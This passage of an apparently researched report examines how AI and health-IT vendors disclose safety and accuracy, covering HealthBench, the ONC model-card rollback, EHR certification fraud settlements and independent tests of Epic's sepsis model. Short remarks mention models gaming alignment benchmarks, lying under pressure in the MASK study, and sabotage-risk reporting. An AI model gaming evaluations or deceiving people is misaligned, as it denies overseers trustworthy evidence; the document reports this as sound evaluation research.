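OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. For 5,000 conversations between a user and an AI system, the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for a good final reply. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Telling someone with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance might earn 10 points, for example, and recommending a dangerous dose might lose 8. A second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score for a conversation is

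score = points earned / maximum positive points

and the overall score is the average across conversations, with a floor of zero.

Suppose a conversation offers 30 positive points. One reply earns 24 but loses 8 for recommending the dangerous dose, so it scores 16/30, or 53 percent. A second reply earns only 16 points, contains nothing harmful, and also scores 53 percent. A physician would much prefer the second reply, but a buyer who sees only the average cannot tell which kind a model tends to give.

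OpenAI commissioned HealthBench, supplied the grader and got the highest score. At launch its o3 model scored 60 percent, against 54 for xAI's Grok 3 and 52 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conflict of interest is less serious than it sounds, because physicians wrote the criteria, and Arora and colleagues found that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. They also reported how scores fall when only the worst of several replies to the same question counts, which a cautious buyer would want to know. OpenAI released the conversations and the code, so a rival or a hospital can rerun the test.

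HealthBench's omissions matter more for a scribe. Its conversations are typed text, and OpenAI generated most of them with the help of language models. Some of the tasks involve clinical documents, but no reply depends on hearing a patient with a strong accent over a crying child. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that HealthBench does not measure health outcomes or performance in particular clinical workflows. It also has no pass mark, so OpenAI does not have to state what score would be too low for use with patients.

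OpenAI still used HealthBench results as sales material when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, calling the model its best yet for health questions.

### When a better model passes for a safer one

Companies could also improve their safety scores without doing any safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected dozens of language models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and factual knowledge, and combined them into a single capabilities score, the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about three quarters of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capabilities.

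Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capabilities. For TruthfulQA, which companies had widely used as a test of honesty, the correlation was about 80 percent. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on honesty. But some tests of bias and of resistance to hostile prompts showed little relation to capabilities, and more capable models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge.

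Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), several of them introduced a test of honesty designed so that a model could not score well simply by knowing more. They first established what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

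Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

A hospital should still count it as a safety gain when a more capable model mishears fewer drug names, because patients are safer whatever the cause. *Safetywashing* criticizes companies for taking credit for safety work they had not done. This criticism matters to a buyer mainly when choosing between two scribes that run on equally capable models, because any difference in safety then has to come from the scribe vendors' own work.

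### Trust pages and principles

A scribe company with no frontier model usually has a trust page that lists its security certificates and privacy commitments, and it often has a set of responsible-AI principles too. The trust page covers data security and legal compliance. It is the only place where an outside body commonly sets the standard and an outside auditor checks that the vendor meets it, though the vendor still chooses which certificates to pursue. This fits Prediction 1 fairly well, because vendors are precise about security, which hospitals already ask about and can check.

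Microsoft has six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They cover nearly every harm a patient could suffer but don't commit the company to an error rate for any of them. Companies can also change their own principles. Google's included a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance until the company removed it in February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses.

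Some scribe vendors go further than principles. In 2025 Abridge published a paper on confabulations, its word for hallucinations, and reported that its checking system caught 97 percent of them in a test set, against 82 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This counts somewhat against prediction 1, since Abridge published a precise figure about serious errors. But a hospital can't tell from a catch rate alone how many errors remain. If the scribe's first drafts contain 100 hallucinations per thousand notes, 3 get through, and if they contain 500, 15 do.

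### Scoring the paperwork

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest attempt to measure how complete vendors' documents are, scores developers out of 100 on whether they disclose such things as training data, risks and use. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average score had fallen to about 40, from 58 a year earlier. They had made the criteria harder, so not all of the drop reflects greater secrecy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed especially little about their training data and about what happened once people used their models.

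Public documentation for medical products is no better. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 radiology AI products with European safety approval. The median product's documentation contained 29 percent of the information they looked for, and the best contained 61 percent. Vendors rarely documented how a product might perform for different groups of patients or in different medical settings, which is close to what the scribe buyer at the start of this section wanted to know.

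*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap in 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often skipped limitations and evaluation. When the researchers added detailed cards to some thinly documented models, downloads of those models rose moderately, so commercial incentives don't always discourage disclosure. Many of the developers were not selling anything, which suggests that ordinary reluctance to write documentation explains part of the gap.

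Frontier developers get mixed marks for safety practice. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment and current harms. In its summer 2026 index, Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The institute relies on public data and information from the companies, so a company that publishes more can earn more credit. Mistral objected to the approach in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), arguing that enterprises can build in the safety controls they need because it releases its models for customers to modify. A bank with many engineers may well do that, but a small hospital probably can't.

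A vendor's safety documents can be long and still incomplete. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes this line from Amodei's essay on slowing AI development.

### What the contract takes back

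OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users warned against treating the output as a "sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice. Its business terms that year made the customer responsible for judging whether the output was accurate and suitable for its purpose. Over the same months, OpenAI was citing its models' scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark. The scores and the terms are consistent, since the best available model can still make mistakes, but a hospital that reads only the launch announcement will misunderstand who bears the risk.

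Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms were similar. Customers had to decide where human review was appropriate and check factual statements in the output before relying on them. Anthropic's usage policy required a qualified professional to review health care advice before it reached a consumer. In September 2025 the company clarified that this rule did not apply to dealings between businesses, which largely left customers to decide how much review to do.

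Both companies generally capped their liability to a business customer at the amount the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. If a scribe vendor on such terms paid $400,000 a year for its model, and a model error contributed to a $3 million injury claim, the vendor could recover at most $400,000 under the cap. The hospital has a separate contract with the scribe vendor, and such contracts can pass duties on again to the hospital or the clinician, as in the PointClickCare and Abridge examples.

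Both developers promised to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims, such as copyright suits over the output, but offered no similar protection against clinical mistakes. Corporate customers had been vocal about copyright, and a developer can estimate that risk across all its customers, whereas a clinical error depends on what a particular physician did with a particular note. The difference may therefore reflect which risks can be insured as much as what vendors care about.

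Software companies have used caps and disclaimers like these for decades, so the clauses don't mean that a vendor knows its product is dangerous. Large hospitals can also negotiate better terms. A buyer could ask for a warranty on the vendor's marketing figures. If Abridge catches 97 percent of hallucinations, it could in principle promise a refund when a hospital's own test finds a rate below 90 percent, provided the two sides first agreed on what counts as a hallucination.

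### The case for letting vendors write

Vendors can disclose problems that an outside auditor might never find. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company had not noticed at the time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other embarrassing disclosures, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Pessimistic theories of disclosure do not predict that a company preparing to sell shares would publish such facts, but a company may prefer to publish them itself if it expects them to come out anyway.

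Vendors have also published safety documents before the law required them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed misalignment risk as practice for obligations that did not yet apply, and appeared with an outside review by METR. GovAI credits company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Without examples to work from, legislators would probably have written vaguer laws or waited longer.

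In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei proposed industry regulation while his company was winning the race. Amodei wants governments to set binding rules for every developer, partly because competition makes it hard for one company to hold back alone.

A law based on vendors' frameworks may cover only the risks those frameworks cover, which is a problem for hospitals. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI scribe that harmed patients one at a time, in different hospitals and over several years, would not meet that definition no matter how many people it hurt.

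## Federal certification of health records software and the AI model card

Most of the safety documents that AI companies publish are voluntary. But since January 2025, ONC, the US government's health IT office, has required vendors in its certification programme for electronic health records software to provide a model card for the predictive tools they supply. On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised a rule, known as HTI-5, that abolishes this requirement. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

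### How certification works

Vendors don't have to certify their software, but few hospitals can afford to use a product without a certificate. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, withholds three quarters of the yearly increase in inpatient rates from a hospital that does not use certified software. If rates rise by 3 percent, that hospital gets 0.75 percent, a loss of $2.25 million on $100 million of Medicare inpatient payments. More than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's briefing *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

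The vendor pays a private laboratory to test the product and a private body to certify it, an issuer-pays arrangement, though ONC authorises both assessors and writes the criteria. There are 60 criteria until HTI-5 takes effect. For most of them, the vendor demonstrates that the software can perform a specified task, following a procedure ONC has published in advance. *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*, by Drummond Group, a company that tests and certifies EHRs, lists many of the security criteria, which include logging out inactive users and protecting the record of who did what from tampering. A few criteria are very easy to meet. For multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity beyond a password), the vendor only has to declare whether its product supports it, and meets the criterion even if the product doesn't.

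None of this covers the quality of the AI inside the EHR. ONC certifies the software module that runs decision-support tools, not the tools themselves, according to its *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023). An EHR could be correctly certified and still contain a sepsis alert that misses most cases of sepsis.

### Passing the test without the feature

Even for the functions that certification does cover, the Justice Department has accused several vendors of passing the test with software that did not work as required. In May 2017 it announced that eClinicalWorks, a large EHR vendor, and several of its employees would pay $155 million to settle such allegations. One criterion required the software to retrieve any drug's code from a standard database. According to the department's press release, the company typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its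 program instead of building that capability. The department also alleged that in some situations the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for drug interactions.

The case fell under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who cause the government to pay money it doesn't owe. Physicians had collected federal incentive payments for using certified software. If the software did not qualify, their claims were false, and the department held the vendor responsible. eClinicalWorks settled without a court deciding whether it was liable.

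NextGen, another EHR vendor, agreed to pay $31 million in July 2023, also without a finding of liability. The department alleged that NextGen had run the certification tests on an auxiliary product designed only for that purpose, which hid that the EHR itself lacked required functions, such as recording vital signs and producing complete clinical summaries. NextGen had also allegedly given customers credits, often worth as much as $10,000, when their recommendation led to a sale. Such credits should concern any hospital that checks a vendor's claims by calling its existing customers, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council advises.

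In Spence's model, tests like these fail because a bad vendor can pass them too cheaply. Typing in 16 codes might take an afternoon, while connecting an EHR to a complete drug database is a substantial engineering project, so a vendor that knows the test in advance can fake a pass for less than an honest vendor spends. Large settlements raise the expected cost of cheating only if somebody finds out. In both cases the certifiers had passed the products, and the whistleblowers came from customers: a software technician who had worked for New York City, and two health professionals in South Dakota's prison system.

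Practice Fusion's misconduct affected medical decisions more directly. In January 2020 the company, which offered an EHR to medical practices, agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. It had sought nearly $1 million for an on-screen alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The department said Practice Fusion had let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its alerts and the conditions that triggered them, and in some cases write the text. The alerts looked to physicians like ordinary medical advice from the EHR.

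Certified EHRs at the time already had to let users look up who had funded developing an alert. That requirement didn't prevent the scheme, which is a reason to expect only modest benefits from any disclosure rule. A label helps only if the vendor fills it in honestly and somebody reads it.

Greenway Health paid $57.25 million in 2019 to settle allegations similar to those against eClinicalWorks. These settlements involve only a handful of vendors among hundreds, so they are weak evidence of how common such cheating is. But the certifiers' tests had missed it, and customers' staff could spot some of it by using the product.

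### What the model card contained

The model card was ONC's attempt to get information about the AI tools that certification did not test. It came from the HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024. The rule applied to predictive tools, meaning software that learns patterns from data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation, such as a sepsis alert or a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. For each tool, the EHR vendor had to supply 31 pieces of information, which ONC called source attributes, though the regulation let vendors mark some as unavailable.

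| Subject | What the card covered | Could the vendor answer "not available"? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who developed the tool and who funded it | No |
| Purpose | Intended use, users and patients | No |
| Limits | Known risks and unsuitable uses | No |
| Development | Training data, use of variables such as race, steps taken to ensure fairness | No |
| The developer's own tests | Accuracy and fairness on data from the same source as the training data | No |
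| Outside tests | Accuracy and fairness on data from elsewhere, and who ran the test | Yes |
| Effect on patients | Studies of outcomes | Yes |
| Monitoring | How the developer tracks accuracy and fairness over time | Only for results on local data |
| Updates | Schedule for updates and how the developer corrects faults | Yes |

A hospital would probably care most about outside tests and effects on patients, but vendors could leave those fields on the card unanswered. A vendor that had never tested its sepsis alert outside the hospitals that supplied the training data could say so and keep its certificate. The card therefore gave vendors no direct reason to run such a test. An admission that nobody had run one would still be useful to a careful buyer, who, according to disclosure theory, would at least not have to guess what the vendor's silence meant.

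Hospitals were also not guaranteed a card for predictive tools they bought separately and connected to the EHR. The EHR vendor owed them a card only for tools it supplied as part of its certified product, including those built by other companies, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. ONC had proposed that the EHR should flag when another company's information was missing, but it did not finalise the proposal, as Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* noted. Hospitals could add missing information themselves, because certified software had to let a limited group of users write and revise the attributes, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology society.

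An AI scribe like McLeod's could easily fall outside the rule, because scribes usually come from a separate company and drafting a note is not obviously a prediction or a recommendation.

HTI-1 only required vendors to give "a limited set of identified users" access to the cards, Healthcare Dive reported at the time. Vendors had to publish information about how they managed the risks of their predictive tools, but not the cards themselves, so a hospital comparing two EHRs would have had to ask each vendor for them.

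### Why ONC removed it

ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule, released in December 2025, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised 7. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14, revises 7 and leaves 39 intact. The final rule also removes the model card and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

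Privacy and security account for most of the difference. Gayed (2026), an investment writer who favours the rule, recounts in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* that ONC had planned to drop all 13 criteria in this area but kept them after most commenters objected. Health care providers had argued that without the criteria, they would have to verify the security features themselves, and vendors might remove features to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

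The same argument applies to the model card. A rural hospital cannot inspect a model's training data any more easily than encryption, and it has no more power to demand an explanation. A large majority of commenters also opposed removing the card, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but removed the card anyway, citing several reasons.

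ONC's first point was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. This is believable, since a doctor responding to an alert at night has no time to read about training data. But some commenters replied that the cards were always meant mainly for the committees that decide which tools to buy, whether to switch them on and how to check them afterwards. A committee might read a card once a year and reject a tool because of it, and this would barely show up in a count of bedside clicks. The requirement had also been in force for less than two years, which is short compared with the life of an EHR contract. ONC's evidence is good on how often clinicians use the cards during care, but it doesn't settle whether committees use them to choose and check tools.

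ONC's second reason was cost. It concluded that it had not seen benefits large enough to justify the expense, and that the burden fell on a relatively small group of developers. The card accounts for only part of the $108.1 million a year that ONC estimated HTI-5 would save. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a permanent saving of that size is worth about $1.54 billion today (108.1 / 0.07), which matches the $1.55 billion in the headlines apart from rounding.

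Some of the work will also move to buyers. A vendor can write one card for all its customers, whereas each hospital must now ask for the information separately. As an illustration, if 3,000 hospitals each spent $10,000 a year on this, the total would be $30 million, more than a quarter of the rule's annual saving. In practice, many hospitals will spend nothing and go without the information.

In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that buyers will gain from fewer requirements because developers will have more time for their customers' particular needs and new companies will find it easier to enter the market. More competition could well help hospitals get better prices and features. It would do less for the quality of predictions because, as Akerlof explained, a vendor gains little from improvements that buyers cannot see.

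ONC's third reason was that other regulators already cover the safety of algorithms. It pointed to the FDA and to the federal rule against discrimination in health care. How much those two cover is a legal question that depends in large part on the FDA's definition of a medical device.

### What the vendors' associations asked for

The EHR Association, the trade group for EHR vendors, had complained about the card from the start. Its main objection to HTI-1 was the timetable. It said ONC had narrowed the decision-support requirements but still left too little time to develop, test and install the upgrades, as Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and uncertainty in the wake of sweeping HTI-1 rule* records. ONC extended some other deadlines in HTI-1 but not those for decision support, according to Fox's *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*. Software companies make the same complaint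 about feasibility when they face many rules that have nothing to do with AI.

When ONC published HTI-5, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had finalised "a number of recommendations" from the association and others. Its statement does not mention the model card. Established vendors did not want all of the proposed deregulation, since the association also praised ONC for abandoning or delaying some of it, including changes to the rules that stop companies from blocking the exchange of patient data.

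The government also had its own reasons to remove the card. HTI-5 carries out two of President Trump's executive orders on deregulation. At the proposal stage, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit from the card and the White House's preference for lighter AI regulation, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. An administration with that policy might have removed the card even if no vendor had asked. The published record fits political preference at least as well as it fits commercial influence.

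HTI-5 also reduces other evidence about how certified products perform. Under the old rules, vendors had to test the usability of safety-critical functions, such as ordering drugs, with real users and report the results. Vendors will now attest that they follow the required design process. The old reports were often poor. A 2015 JAMA study by Ratwani and colleagues of reports from 41 vendors found that 63 percent had tested with fewer than the recommended 15 people. But outsiders could spot this by reading the reports, and it will be harder to spot from an attestation. HTI-5 also ends formal annual plans for testing software in real use and limits the reporting of results mainly to data-exchange functions.

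Economic theory's third prediction was that vendors would accept rules about processes more readily than rules requiring results for each product. The changes in HTI-5 only partly fit this. Vendors no longer have to produce model cards or usability results, both of which described particular products. But ONC also removed the risk-management duty, which was a rule about process. The associations' public complaints about deadlines also don't show that they objected most to publishing results.

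### Where the FDA's authority stops

Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal, such as a heart trace.
2. It works by displaying or analysing medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
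4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The main change favoured vendors. Previously the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

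| Tool | FDA's position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for a stroke on a brain scan | Device | It analyses an image |
| Alarm that detects possible sepsis and calls for immediate action | Device | The clinician has no time to review the basis |
| Treatment options, with the evidence for each | Not a device | The clinician can check the reasoning |
| One recommendation, where only one is clinically appropriate | FDA does not enforce the device rules | The tool meets the other conditions |
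| Forecast of missed appointments or demand for beds | Not a device | Congress excluded administrative software |

A readmission score may or may not need FDA review, depending largely on whether the vendor sells it for planning beds or for deciding how to treat a patient. This gives the vendor some control over its own regulation. The vendor may avoid review by describing a product as support for a clinician's judgement, and a hospital might then use the product much more heavily than the description implies.

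The line between devices and other software is also clearer in the guidance than in hospitals. The FDA authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in April 2024, years after hospitals had begun using sepsis alerts built into their EHRs. A buyer can't assume that the FDA has reviewed a tool just because the guidance would class it as a device.

ONC's argument about overlap is therefore strong for software that reads scans, which the FDA usually reviews before hospitals use it, but weak for the exempt tools. Those tools are exempt only if a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, so the FDA recommends that vendors explain a tool's logic, data and validation. A vendor that follows this advice will produce something like part of a model card. But the FDA doesn't review exempt products, so it doesn't routinely check whether the explanation exists or is accurate.

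The discrimination rule requires hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use variables such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It doesn't require vendors to tell them. Hospitals still have this legal duty, but ONC has made it harder to carry out by removing the model card, which had to indicate whether a tool used such variables.

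### What a hospital must now get by contract

From 28 December, a hospital will have a right to most of this information only if its contract grants one. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update to the model. The update requirement matters because an EHR vendor can replace the model behind a sepsis alert without changing anything the physician sees, and the old model's card could then be worse than having no card.

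A hospital that copies the federal list would also inherit its weaknesses. A hospital with enough bargaining power should ask for the outside test results that HTI-1 let vendors omit, and for cards for tools it buys separately from the EHR. It could start from a voluntary template, such as the Coalition for Health AI's model card. It should also refuse terms like PointClickCare's that would stop it from sharing test results.

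The contract needs a separate clause on monitoring. HTI-1 required developers to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, including loss of accuracy as patients and treatments change. Without that duty, the hospital has to monitor the tool itself unless the contract requires the vendor to do it. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals record how often clinicians override an alert or reverse an output. Those records could reveal a decline in accuracy, but they could also show only that clinicians have stopped paying attention.

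Many small hospitals will have to accept the terms the vendor offers. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that health care organisations asked the federal government for help evaluating AI tools only months before HTI-5. Certified vendors must keep the model cards available until the rule takes effect, so a small hospital can save the cards for its current tools before 28 December at little cost, and later compare them with how the tools perform on its own patients.

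## Independent tests of vendor claims, and how often hospitals run their own

Researchers have checked a vendor's accuracy figures against hospital results more often for the Epic Sepsis Model than for any other product. The model is an alert that comes with the most widely used EHR in the US. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals badly want a warning. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly.

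### What Epic reported and what Michigan found

Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic described its accuracy using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. Epic reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

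In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this against records from 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 percent. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

An AUROC describes how well a model ranks patients, but nurses and doctors see only an alert, which fires when the score passes a threshold. Three other measures describe how well an alert works:

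- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert catches.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom the alert stays silent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

At a threshold of 6, the alert fired in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Its specificity was 83 percent, but its positive predictive value was only 12 percent, so about seven of every eight alerts were false. The alert also gave doctors little new information, since it identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

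Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Epic's test could count such a warning as a success even though it would be of little use to a hospital.

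It is hard to say how much commercial interest influenced Epic's choice of billing codes. Every hospital already has them, so Epic could have chosen them for convenience. But they also gave the model a better score than a stricter definition would have, and customers were adopting the model without asking for a stricter definition.

Michigan is one hospital, and the original model's performance varied widely between sites. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's figures would therefore have been about right for some hospitals.

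In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of the original model and got an average AUROC of 0.65. They found that nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance, so the average is little help to a hospital, whose own result could be far from it.

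Journals and reporters may also prefer striking failures, and a hospital that finds its alert works as advertised has little reason to write a paper about it. But independent researchers do publish results that roughly support the vendor. Patel and colleagues also looked at Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.73 at one site, and five outside studies averaged 0.70. The gap between Epic's results and independent ones was unusually wide for sepsis.

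### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients, whereas the first version used one fixed formula for every hospital. Epic told researchers that the second version had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The researchers all worked for universities or health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

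| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 20% |

This time Epic's figures held up. Three of the four systems matched or beat the bottom of Epic's range, and Michigan fell just short of it. The new version also did better than the old one on every measure at every site. Wong and colleagues checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major ones beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group.

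Scores from the first hour are unreliable if the patient has not yet had a blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30 of every 100 sepsis cases. The alert caught 60 percent of the remaining 70, or about 42 of the original 100. Many of the excluded patients probably arrived visibly ill and didn't need software to identify them, but a hospital that expects the alert to catch 60 percent of all its sepsis cases would be overestimating it.

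### How a good score produces mostly false alarms

At Michigan the new model had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.82, but 87 percent of its alerts were wrong because sepsis is uncommon.

Take 1,000 visits. At Michigan's rate of 4.1 percent, 41 of the patients have sepsis and 959 do not. With a sensitivity of 60 percent, the alert catches about 25 of the 41. Its specificity is 83 percent, so it wrongly fires for 17 percent of the 959, or 163 patients. That makes 188 alerts, of which 25 are correct:

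positive predictive value = 25 / (25 + 163) = 13%

The general formula, where p is the share of patients who have the condition, is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If 30 percent of patients had sepsis instead, the same alert, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would be right 60 percent of the time.

A buyer who compares only AUROCs can therefore pick the wrong product. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC in the study, but Oregon's alerts were more often correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A vendor that tests its model in a hospital with many very sick patients can report a higher positive predictive value than a small community hospital would probably get from the same model.

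An alert with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. If a nurse can rule out sepsis in two minutes, checking eight patients to find one case may be worthwhile. The burden grows when staff want to know who will soon become ill rather than who will at some point during the stay. At Michigan, staff would have had to check about 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Clinicians who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones.

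### Choosing the definition and the patients

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. From March to August 2024, the model scored patients, but clinicians did not see the scores. Hiding the scores avoided a problem in the four-system study, where the alerts were already live. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as a sepsis case, so the alert can appear more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

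Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, reported the Massachusetts results for 198,494 visits. A vendor could honestly advertise any of the three AUROCs: 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the one Epic used to train the model, and 0.85 under one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

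The choice of patients made an even larger difference. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank a sprained wrist below a dangerous infection. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Epic's definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Doctors are more likely to need help with those patients, so a hospital should ask which patients a vendor's figure includes before comparing it with a competitor's.

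Reputation appears to have had some effect on Epic. Outsiders published a poor result in 2021, the company released a better model in 2022, and its new figures held up in an independent test. This fits the theory that vendors fix faults once buyers can see them, but Epic may have started work on the new version before the criticism, so the criticism may not have prompted it.

Customers were much slower to respond. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. One reason may be the work involved in adopting the new version. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 past visits, which a small hospital might struggle to do. The original model's weak results, long known to researchers, still matter to patients in the hospitals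 that use it. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the new alert saves lives.

### Scribes are harder to check

A hospital can test a sepsis alert with data it already has, because its records eventually show which patients met a definition of sepsis. Those records don't show whether an AI scribe's note is accurate, so someone has to listen to the recording and compare it with the note line by line. If two reviewers each checked 300 fifteen-minute visits, they would spend a combined 150 hours just listening.

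This probably explains why independent studies of scribes have produced better evidence about time than about errors. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, which Lukac and colleagues published in 2025, 238 physicians used Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's scribe, or neither. Nabla's users spent about 10 percent less time on notes than physicians without a scribe, while Microsoft's users showed no clear saving. Physicians also reported that both products occasionally made clinically significant mistakes. The trial was a fair test of the time savings that vendors advertise, but for accuracy it relied on what busy physicians noticed and remembered.

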